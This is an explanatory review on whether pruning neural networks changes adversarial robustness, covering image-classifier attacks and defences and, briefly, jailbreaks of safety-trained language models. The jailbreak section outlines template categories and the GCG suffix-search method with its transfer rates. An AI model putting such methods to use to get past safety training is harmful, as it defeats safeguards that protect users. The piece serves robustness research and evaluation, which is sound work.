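# Network Sparsity and Adversarial Robustness: The Vision Evidence and Whether It Transfers to Jailbreaks

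## What are pruning, adversarial examples and jailbreaks?

Pruning shrinks a neural network by setting some of its weights to zero. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Since 2018 researchers have studied whether pruned image classifiers are harder or easier to fool than the networks they came from, and their results conflict. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) later took the question to language models and reported that lightly pruned chat models refused more jailbreak prompts than the unpruned originals.

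### Weights, sparsity and masks

Each unit (or neuron) in a network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten is nonzero. The dense model is the network before pruning.

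Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of pruning methods that aim to preserve robustness, describe pruning as the choice of a mask: a list $m$ of ones and zeros, one for each weight, where a zero deletes the weight. For a network with $p$ weights and a target sparsity $s$, the mask may keep $k = p(1-s)$ of them, and the ideal mask is the one with the lowest remaining loss:

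$$\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_i L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, $\|m\|_0$ for the number of ones in the mask, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ for a training input and its correct label. Large networks have too many possible masks to solve this by trying each one. There are six ways to keep two weights out of four, but the chat models in the 2024 study have about seven billion weights each. Many practical methods therefore score every weight and delete those with the lowest scores.

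Magnitude pruning uses the simplest score, the absolute value of the weight. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a different one under the name Wanda. Their score for the weight connecting input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the norm (overall size) of that input across a small sample of text. The two scores can disagree completely. Take a neuron with four inputs and a target of 50% sparsity:

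| Weight | Norm of its input | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights 0.1 and 0.3, while Wanda deletes −0.5 and 0.8. Deleting 0.1, the smallest weight, does the most damage because it multiplies by far the largest input and so contributes most to the neuron's output.

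The numbers in the example are invented, but large language models do have a few internal features about 100 times larger than the rest, and Sun and colleagues designed their score around this imbalance. At 50% sparsity and with no retraining, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model averaged 54.2% on seven standard tasks after Wanda and 46.9% after magnitude pruning, compared with 60.0% for the dense model. For the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2, Wanda lowered the average only from 67.1% to 67.0%. They also found that language models do better when each weight's score is compared only with those of other weights feeding the same neuron, as in the table, instead of with the whole layer. They found no such benefit in image classifiers, so at least one pruning result does not transfer between the two kinds of network.

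Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole rows, neurons, filters (the pattern detectors of an image network) or layers, which makes the network itself smaller. Unstructured pruning preserves accuracy better at a given sparsity, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros. N:M sparsity is a compromise in which at most N of every M neighbouring weights may be non-zero, and Nvidia's chips can exploit the 2:4 version. This pruning reduces accuracy somewhat. For example, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model fell to 48.5% accuracy when pruned to the 2:4 pattern with Wanda.

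Methods also differ in when they prune. The classical approach is to train a dense network, prune it, and then fine-tune the remaining weights to recover lost accuracy, in one round or several. Some methods prune before the main training run by searching for a sparse subnetwork that will train well by itself. Others prune during training, deleting some weights and restoring others. Wanda prunes after training but skips the fine-tuning.

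### Adversarial examples as a search

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition. If a classifier labels an image $x$ correctly, an adversarial example is another valid image $z$ that it labels wrongly, within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ called the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, so each colour value can change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attacker has searched the whole budget.

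Such small changes can succeed because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a single neuron with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if $m$ is 0.1, shifting each value by 8/255 (about 0.031) moves the output by about 9.6. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

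The same reasoning gave them a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it makes the classifier's error worse. FGSM takes one step of full size in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this design was meant to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the more thorough version. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

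Extra steps can make an attack stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attack. It classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, since a better search may find an example that a weaker one missed.

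Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make that bound tighter and less dependent on who runs the test. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry's group, AutoAttack left 44.0% accuracy, a modest drop. Many published defences did much worse. Of 49 models, 13 lost more than ten percentage points against the robust accuracy in their own papers, and eight lost more than thirty. One of them kept 89.5% accuracy under one of the two PGD versions and 0% under the other. Such a gap can arise from gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The reliability of a claim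 that pruning improves robustness therefore depends largely on the attack used to test it.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss, and on handwritten digits the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then stated the general problem as a minimum over a maximum:

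$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that increases the loss on this image the most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum anew for every batch of training images. The quality of this approximation matters. Networks trained with FGSM at a large budget learned to handle FGSM's narrow set of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD.

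### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After its initial training on text, developers usually give it safety training so that it declines harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, some of which pruning deletes.

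People wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand as templates, blocks of text into which an attacker can insert any harmful request. Hasan and colleagues sort the ones they used into three types. The attacker can ask the model to answer as a character (role-playing), hide the request inside another task (attention-shifting), or pretend that the model is running in a mode where its rules do not apply (privileged execution).

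*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which automates the writing of jailbreaks. GCG leaves the request unchanged and uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, a string of tokens placed after the request, that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It is the jailbreak most similar to PGD, but its search is harder because tokens can't be adjusted slightly along a gradient as pixels can. Each token has to be replaced with a different one, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements are worth trying. Suffixes found using small open models also worked on some commercial systems of 2023, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude.

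Neither kind of jailbreak has a perturbation budget like those used for images. A template may be many times longer than the request it contains, and a suffix need not resemble language.

### Scoring an attack

Deciding whether an image attack worked is easy, because the label is either right or wrong. A jailbreak needs a judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the attack obtained compliance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts at each as

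$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict on the response $y_{it}$ to the request $q_i$. The number of attempts matters a good deal. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but at least one of 90 succeeds about 60% of the time.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Keyword matching, a common method in 2023, counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023). A model that rambles or answers a different question then counts as jailbroken. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 2 on 50 requests and got a success rate of 34% with keywords, 4% with a trained classifier and 18% with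 a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, the average success rate across three models was 96.0% with keywords and 2.7% with the grading model. Of 50 sampled responses from one of those models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

Judges have improved since, though unevenly. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. The best, JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one, agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. On a harder set without outright refusals, about a third of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge marked as successful were failures according to the human labels. Test sets also differ in how many distinct harmful behaviours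 they contain. *HarmBench* (2024) has 510, while the older AdvBench, which Zou's group introduced with GCG, has 58.

Hasan and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to classify responses as refused, incomplete or correct, and they counted both incomplete and correct answers as successful jailbreaks. Their attack success rate is therefore the share of prompts that the model did not refuse. This measure is useful for studying pruning because it prevents a pruned model from looking safer merely by giving worse harmful answers, as it could with a judge that grades quality. But it also equates safety with refusal, an assumption that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe as increasingly disputed. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures it validly in both cases.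 Using the same prompts and the same number of attempts for the dense and the pruned model meets the first condition. The second can still fail if pruning changes the style of the answers and the judge makes more mistakes on one style.

### Why the question arose

Developers routinely compress language models to reduce the memory and computation they need. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models made by pruning the larger Mistral Small 3.1 and then training the pruned models to imitate its outputs, a procedure called distillation. The small model in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) and the Polish model in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) were also made by pruning followed by distillation. According to *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026), teams typically approve a compressed model for release based on its accuracy, how well it predicts text and how similar it is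 to the original. None of these checks measures resistance to jailbreaks. The 2024 study's results may not apply to these developers' models, because it removed individual weights with Wanda and did no further training.

Hasan and colleagues looked to computer vision for a precedent and found mixed evidence. They cite work in which compression had inconsistent effects on adversarial robustness, and other work in which pruning helped image models handle noisy inputs. They also cite a review by Pavlitska and Grolig (2023), *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, which reports contradictory experiments. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still described a comprehensive understanding of how the two interact as lacking.

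## Does pruning alone make an image classifier harder to fool?

This question concerns networks that are never trained on attacked images, either before or after pruning. In 2018 two groups gave opposite answers. Part of the disagreement is explained by how much each group pruned, but the attacks they used did not settle the rest.

### The opposed results of 2018

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST handwritten digits. They deleted either the smallest weights or the filters with the smallest average weights in one step, then fine-tuned the rest for ten epochs (passes through the training data). For each method, they chose the smallest network that kept its accuracy on clean images. They also pruned a 28-layer residual network, in which layers add their output to their input, and tested it on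 CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent, with FGSM at the largest of three budgets.

| Network | Removed | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 0% | 99.0 | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, weights pruned | 98% | 99.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, filters pruned | 75% | 98.8 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, dense | 0% | 95.2 | 42.4 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, weights pruned | 94% | 94.7 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
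| CIFAR-10, filters pruned | 60% | 94.5 | 21.7 | 0.0 |

Every pruned network did worse than its dense original under FGSM. On MNIST, the gap was wider at a smaller perturbation budget, a tenth of the pixel range, where the dense network kept 70.3% accuracy and the weight-pruned one 47.1%. PGD broke all six networks almost completely, leaving one dense network with 0.5% accuracy, so its results cannot rank them. Wang and colleagues also ran a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees the network's predictions but not its weights. The weight-pruned MNIST network did about as well as the dense one (59.2% against 59.6%), and only the filter-pruned network was clearly weaker, at 52.6%. Wang and colleagues suspected that pruning had reduced the networks' capacity. According to Pavlitska and Grolig, the work went unpublished because its experimental evidence was not solid enough.

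In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) pruned networks in rounds, each time deleting the smallest third of the remaining weights and then retraining. They used two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10, a VGG-style network and a 32-layer residual network. They trained ten copies of each CIFAR-10 network.

One of their measures of robustness was accuracy under FGSM and a randomized variant of it. The other was the average size of the perturbation that an attack needed:

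$$r_2 = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ classified correctly}\} \cdot \|x - \tilde{x}\|_2\big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the adversarial version of the image $x$, and an image the network already gets wrong counts as zero. They found $\tilde{x}$ with two attacks. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, steps to the closest estimated boundary between classes, and repeats. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses an optimizer to search for a small perturbation that changes the label.

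Both measures rose with sparsity up to some threshold and then fell sharply. The needed perturbation could start shrinking before accuracy on clean images did. Two heavily pruned MNIST networks that Guo and colleagues took from earlier work illustrate this:

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average perturbation, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
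| LeNet-300-100, sparse | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, sparse | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Pruning LeNet-300-100 this far improved its accuracy under FGSM but also let DeepFool succeed with smaller changes. LeNet-5 got worse on both measures.

Sparse activations (neuron outputs) gave a similar curve. Guo and colleagues trained LeNet-300-100 with a penalty on the size of its activations. As the share of inactive neurons feeding the last layer rose from 45% to 76%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9%. When the share reached 95%, accuracy fell to 21.0%. The paper also presents theorems that link sparsity to lower sensitivity.

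A NeurIPS reviewer of *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) objected that workshop papers from the same year had reached the opposite conclusion and that Guo and colleagues had not explained why. The degree of pruning offers a partial explanation. Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest network that kept its clean accuracy, and removed 94% to 98% of the weights. This approach tends to select networks in the range where, in Guo's results, robustness has begun to fall but clean accuracy has not. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also cites Guo's results as support for a non-monotonic relationship between model size and robustness.

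That explanation doesn't account for every result. Wang's filter-pruned networks became less robust after losing only 60% to 75% of their parameters, although removing whole filters does more damage than removing the same number of scattered weights. Guo's 98%-sparse LeNet-300-100 became more robust to FGSM, while Wang's 98%-sparse digit network became less robust. The two networks had different architectures, and one was pruned gradually and the other in a single step.

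### Filters, layers and the missing PGD results

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that pruning makes image classifiers harder to fool. They removed whole filters or layers, usually in one round, then fine-tuned on clean images for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Removing 10% of the filters from a 56-layer residual network raised its accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 from 21.6% to 25.3%, and its clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Removing layers instead raised accuracy under FGSM by 3.2 points, but removing both raised it by only 0.4. MobileNetV2, a compact network, gained 0.6 to 1.4 points, and the older VGG16 lost 2.2.

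These effects are small, and the tables don't report the spread across training runs. Even the improved residual network misclassified about three quarters of the images when they were perturbed by a single gradient step. Jordao and Pedrini also trained the smaller architecture from random weights, and it gained 3.6 points on one training schedule and 1.6 on another. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the network being slightly smaller, whether or not it was pruned.

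They also tested an attacker who does not know about the pruning. The pruned residual network kept 32.7% accuracy on FGSM images made with the dense one, compared with 25.3% on images made with its own gradients. They took this as further evidence for pruning as a defence. However, the dense network did about as well in the reverse test, with 33.9% accuracy on images made with the pruned network. The advantage is therefore not specific to pruning, since an attack weakens whenever the attacker's network differs from the target.

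In their review, Pavlitska and Grolig note that both positive studies retrained their networks after pruning and that neither reported results for PGD. They conclude that retraining is important for robustness. But retraining cannot explain why the 2018 studies disagreed, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their pruned networks. Jordao and Pedrini also found that removing a single filter often improved robustness without any fine-tuning. This worked for about 80% of the filters if they accepted a loss of up to one point of clean accuracy, but for only 8% if they accepted no loss.

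The lack of PGD results is more serious. In Wang's CIFAR-10 experiment, the dense network beat the weight-pruned one by 18 points under FGSM but by only half a point under PGD. A large difference under a one-step attack can therefore disappear under a better one, and so could a gain of four points. Guo's evidence is stronger on this count because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are iterative.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

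*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking. An operation without a usable derivative leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Random choices during classification change the gradient from one run to the next. Very long chains of computation make the gradient vanish or explode.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all presented as robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

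Gradient masking often leaves signs in a defence's test results. One-step attacks can succeed more often than iterative ones, and attacks without access to the gradient can succeed more often than attacks with it. Random sampling can find adversarial examples that the gradient search misses. Attacks can also fail to improve with a larger perturbation budget, or fail on some images even when the attacker may change them without limit.

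Passing these checks is not enough, so Athalye and colleagues also ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. If it uses an operation with no useful derivative, the attacker can run the real network forwards but replace that operation with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this second technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

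Ordinary weight pruning does not inherently introduce any of the three causes of masking. The pruning mask is fixed, and the remaining network is as differentiable as before. In Wang's results, PGD was far stronger than FGSM on every network, so the most obvious sign of masking is also absent. Masking can still arise by accident, but it is a much greater danger in defences that make activations sparse, because these choose which neurons to silence separately for each image. Gui and colleagues note that such methods do not reduce the size of the model. These defences are relevant here because they were early attempts to get robustness from sparsity, and later attacks on them show how far a robustness figure can fall.

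### Two broken defences based on sparse activations

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, silenced neurons at random, mostly those with small activations. For a layer with activations $h_j$, the method makes $r$ random draws with replacement. Each draw picks neuron $j$ with probability

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

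The method sets a neuron to zero if no draw picks it. It divides each remaining activation by its chance of being kept, $1-(1-p_j)^r$, so that its average value stays the same. With four draws in a layer whose activations are 6, 3, 1 and 0, the largest activation is kept 97% of the time, the second 76% and the third 34%. When the third is kept, it is multiplied by about 2.9.

Dhillon and colleagues applied this to an already trained CIFAR-10 network without fine-tuning. They tested it mainly with FGSM and reported higher accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over ten random runs at each step, and reported that accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

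That result depended on a mistake. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), a joint correction by an inventor of the defence and one of its attackers, reports that the attackers had tested a weakened copy. The original defence averages its output over many random runs. The copy omitted this step and had to make twice as many draws per layer to keep its clean accuracy at about 83%, so it silenced fewer neurons. The published attack mostly failed against the correct version. Even after 10,000 steps, it pushed fewer than half of the images into a class of the attacker's choice.

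Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of masking. They made adversarial images on the undefended network and tried them on the defended one. These attacks succeeded 70% of the time, more often than the attack that used the defended network's own gradients. They therefore applied BPDA, running images through the defended network but taking gradients from the undefended one, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

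*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed a defence that deliberately masks gradients without using randomness. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output jump. For example, suppose a layer keeps one activation and its two largest are 5.01 and 5.00. Raising the second by 0.02 sets the first to zero, and the input to every later layer changes abruptly. A gradient describes the output only between two such jumps, so an attacker can learn little from it about the output beyond them.

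The defence's own evaluation included PGD and a test with images made on a separately trained network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the second test as weak and not adaptive. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a tenth of the activations kept, the reported accuracy was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, which smooths out the fluctuations. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

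The second figure is far below what adversarial training achieves alone, so the defence had cancelled the benefit of the training. Tramèr and colleagues trace such failures to a weak attack during training, the same problem that left FGSM-trained networks open to PGD. They broke all thirteen defences they studied, although almost all the original papers had included some form of adaptive attack. They conclude that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the underlying ideas are worthless.

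### A positive result with PGD

In August 2026, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini reported the PGD results that the earlier positive studies lacked, in *Domain-Aware Pruning*. Their main aim was domain generalization, which means training on some kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches, and classifying another kind, such as cartoons. Their method compares how each training domain would change a given weight. It tends to keep the weight if the domains agree on whether to raise or lower it, and to delete it if they disagree. The weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the mask.

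They attacked a dense 50-layer residual network and an 80%-sparse version of it on two image collections, PACS (seven classes) and OfficeHome (65 classes). The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD on the training domains.

| Budget | PACS, dense | PACS, sparse | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.0 | 96.2 | 82.0 | 78.3 |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
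| 1/255 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 39.2 | 54.6 |
| 2/255 | 35.5 | 69.3 | 19.1 | 34.5 |
| 4/255 | 15.7 | 40.7 | 8.0 | 15.2 |
| 8/255 | 5.7 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The sparse model's advantage peaked at 34 points on PACS and was smaller under FGSM. On domains unseen in training, it also did better at small perturbation budgets, but at 8/255 the difference was less than half a point on both datasets. The weights were not fine-tuned after pruning, so the result also goes against the pattern that Pavlitska and Grolig saw in the older studies.

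Sazdar and colleagues used small budgets, which avoided the problem in Wang's experiment, where PGD left nothing to compare. Their results also lack two of the usual signs of masking, since PGD was stronger than FGSM at every budget and accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew.

But Sazdar and colleagues ran PGD for only five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others, with each step half the size of the budget. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, continuing until the attack stopped improving. If ten steps are enough to break the dense network but not the sparse one, part of the gap between them exists because the attack stopped too early. Sazdar and colleagues also do not report using AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, or testing the dense network's adversarial images on the sparse one, the simple check that exposed the weakness of stochastic activation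 pruning.

The experiment also can't show that sparsity caused the improvement. The sparse model went through up to 100,000 steps of mask training that the dense model did not, and the attack tests include no network pruned by another method. Magnitude pruning to the same sparsity would have needed retraining to be a fair comparison, because it cut accuracy on unseen PACS domains to 47% before any attack. Sazdar and colleagues hypothesize that the weights on which domains disagree may also be the ones that attackers exploit.

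### What survives strong attacks

Pruning alone does not protect a network at the usual budget of 8/255. Wang's pruned CIFAR-10 networks had 0% accuracy under PGD, and the best of Sazdar's sparse models had about 12%, which better attacks can only lower.

Comparisons between dense and pruned networks are less certain because measured robust accuracies are only upper bounds, so the network with the higher figure may not be the more robust one. This applies to both the losses Wang found under FGSM and the gains Jordao and Pedrini found.

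The best-supported positive findings are the larger perturbations that Guo and colleagues measured at moderate sparsity and the small-budget results of Sazdar and colleagues. Both come from iterative attacks, and both would mean that an attacker has to change the image somewhat more. In Guo's data, however, DeepFool did not succeed on some images with the residual networks. DeepFool has no distance limit and should eventually succeed on every image, so the search itself may have been failing on that architecture.

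The evidence that very heavy pruning makes a classifier easier to fool is somewhat broader, because both groups found this in 2018 with different networks and attacks. In both cases, robustness fell while clean accuracy was still close to the dense network's, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

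## Can an adversarially trained network be pruned and stay robust?

Ordinary training leaves a classifier with almost no robustness at the usual perturbation budget, so pruning can't reduce it much. Adversarial training adds robustness that pruning could remove. In tests by Piras and colleagues, adversarially trained 18-layer residual networks (ResNet-18) correctly classified between 43% and 50% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Adversarial pruning methods aim to remove weights from such a network while preserving its robustness.

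Pruning an adversarially trained network while keeping it robust is harder than ordinary pruning. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, found that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero than ordinary ones, so fewer weights can be removed with little loss of performance.

### Pruned against dense, and pruned against small

A developer who already has a robust network and wants to know how much pruning will degrade it should compare the pruned network with the dense original. If a fixed memory limit forces a choice between pruning a large network and training a small one, the developer should instead compare the pruned network with a small network of equal size. The same pruned network can do well in one comparison and badly in the other.

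Ye and colleagues made both. Their method combines adversarial training with pruning through the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a way of splitting a hard optimization problem into two easier ones. It keeps two copies of the weights, a trained copy $\theta$ and an exactly sparse copy $z$. Each round trains $\theta$ on images attacked with PGD, with a penalty that pulls it towards $z$:

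$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - z + u\|^2$$

Here $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty and $u$ adds up the past differences between the two copies, so the pull grows wherever they continue to differ. The method then recomputes $z$ by keeping the largest entries of $\theta + u$ and setting the rest to zero. After enough rounds the unwanted weights are close to zero, and deleting them does little damage.

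To make the second comparison fair, Ye and colleagues built each network in several widths and pruned whole filters, so that a wide network pruned to width 1 had the same architecture as one trained at width 1. The table gives percent accuracy under PGD, with perturbations of up to 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Dense original | Pruned | Small, trained from scratch |
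|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 8 to 1 | 93.5 | 92.2 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, width 16 to 8 | 49.3 | 48.0 | 47.3 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, width 16 to 4 | 49.3 | 47.2 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, width 16 to 1 | 49.3 | 38.0 | 34.4 |

Every pruned network in the table is less robust than its dense original and more robust than the small network. Whether pruning "helps" or "hurts" robustness therefore depends on which of the two is the baseline. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) reports both findings from this work: robustness falls as compression rises, but a pruned large network is more robust than an unpruned one with a similar number of weights.

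On MNIST the small network failed to train, scoring 11.4%, the same as labeling every image a one. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with ten runs each, and almost every run got stuck at that score. Yet the pruned network of the same shape reached 92.2%, so a network this small can be robust even though adversarial training from scratch fails to make it so.

The CIFAR-10 gaps are much smaller, and the tables omit the spread between runs, so a difference of 0.7 points may be noise. The pruned networks also had more training in total. Ye and colleagues partly corrected for this by doubling the training time of small networks whose loss was still falling.

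Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) met a similar obstacle in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*. Neurons in spiking networks exchange on-off pulses to save energy, and the researchers found it infeasible to adversarially train very sparse versions of these networks directly. Instead, they trained and pruned an ordinary network for robustness, then converted it to a spiking one with as few as 1% of the weights.

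### Learning which weights to keep

Also in 2019, Gui and colleagues combined several kinds of compression in a single adversarial training problem, called Adversarially Trained Model Compression (ATMC). ATMC writes each layer's weight matrix as $W = UV + C$ and limits the total number of nonzero entries in the three matrices. It also limits how many distinct nonzero values each matrix can contain, so each entry can be stored in fewer bits (quantization). According to Pavlitska and Grolig, the results suggest that compression designed with robustness in mind can preserve both accuracy and robustness, while naive compression may reduce robustness. But ATMC can reach a given file size by using fewer nonzero weights or fewer bits per weight, so its results do not isolate the effect of sparsity.

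Both methods still assume that small weights matter least. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, dropped that assumption and let the adversarial loss decide. HYDRA works as follows:

1. Train the dense network adversarially.
2. Give each weight $\theta_j$ a score proportional to the weight itself:
$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{\text{in}}}} \cdot \frac{\theta_j}{\max_i |\theta_i|}$$
where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer and the maximum covers the layer's weights.
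3. Freeze the weights and train the scores. For each batch of images, keep only the weights with the largest scores (ignoring sign), attack this pruned network with PGD, and adjust the scores to reduce the loss.
4. After 20 epochs, delete the weights with the smallest scores for good.
5. Train the remaining weights adversarially for another 100 epochs.

Step 3 needs a trick. A weight is either in or out, so a tiny change in its score usually changes nothing and the true gradient is zero. HYDRA computes the gradient as if the mask entry $m_j$ were the score itself, an approximation called straight-through estimation:

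$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial (\theta_j m_j)} \cdot \theta_j$$

Suppose the method has switched off a weight of 0.2, and the loss would fall by 3 per unit of that weight. The approximate gradient for the weight's score is 0.2 × −3 = −0.6, so the score rises. If this continues over many batches, the score overtakes that of another weight and the switched-off weight returns to the network. Sehwag and colleagues found that the final masks kept some small weights and deleted some larger ones, which magnitude pruning cannot do.

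The method was tested on VGG16, a 16-layer image network, against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. The unpruned network had 51.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Sparsity | HYDRA | Magnitude pruning | Compact network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
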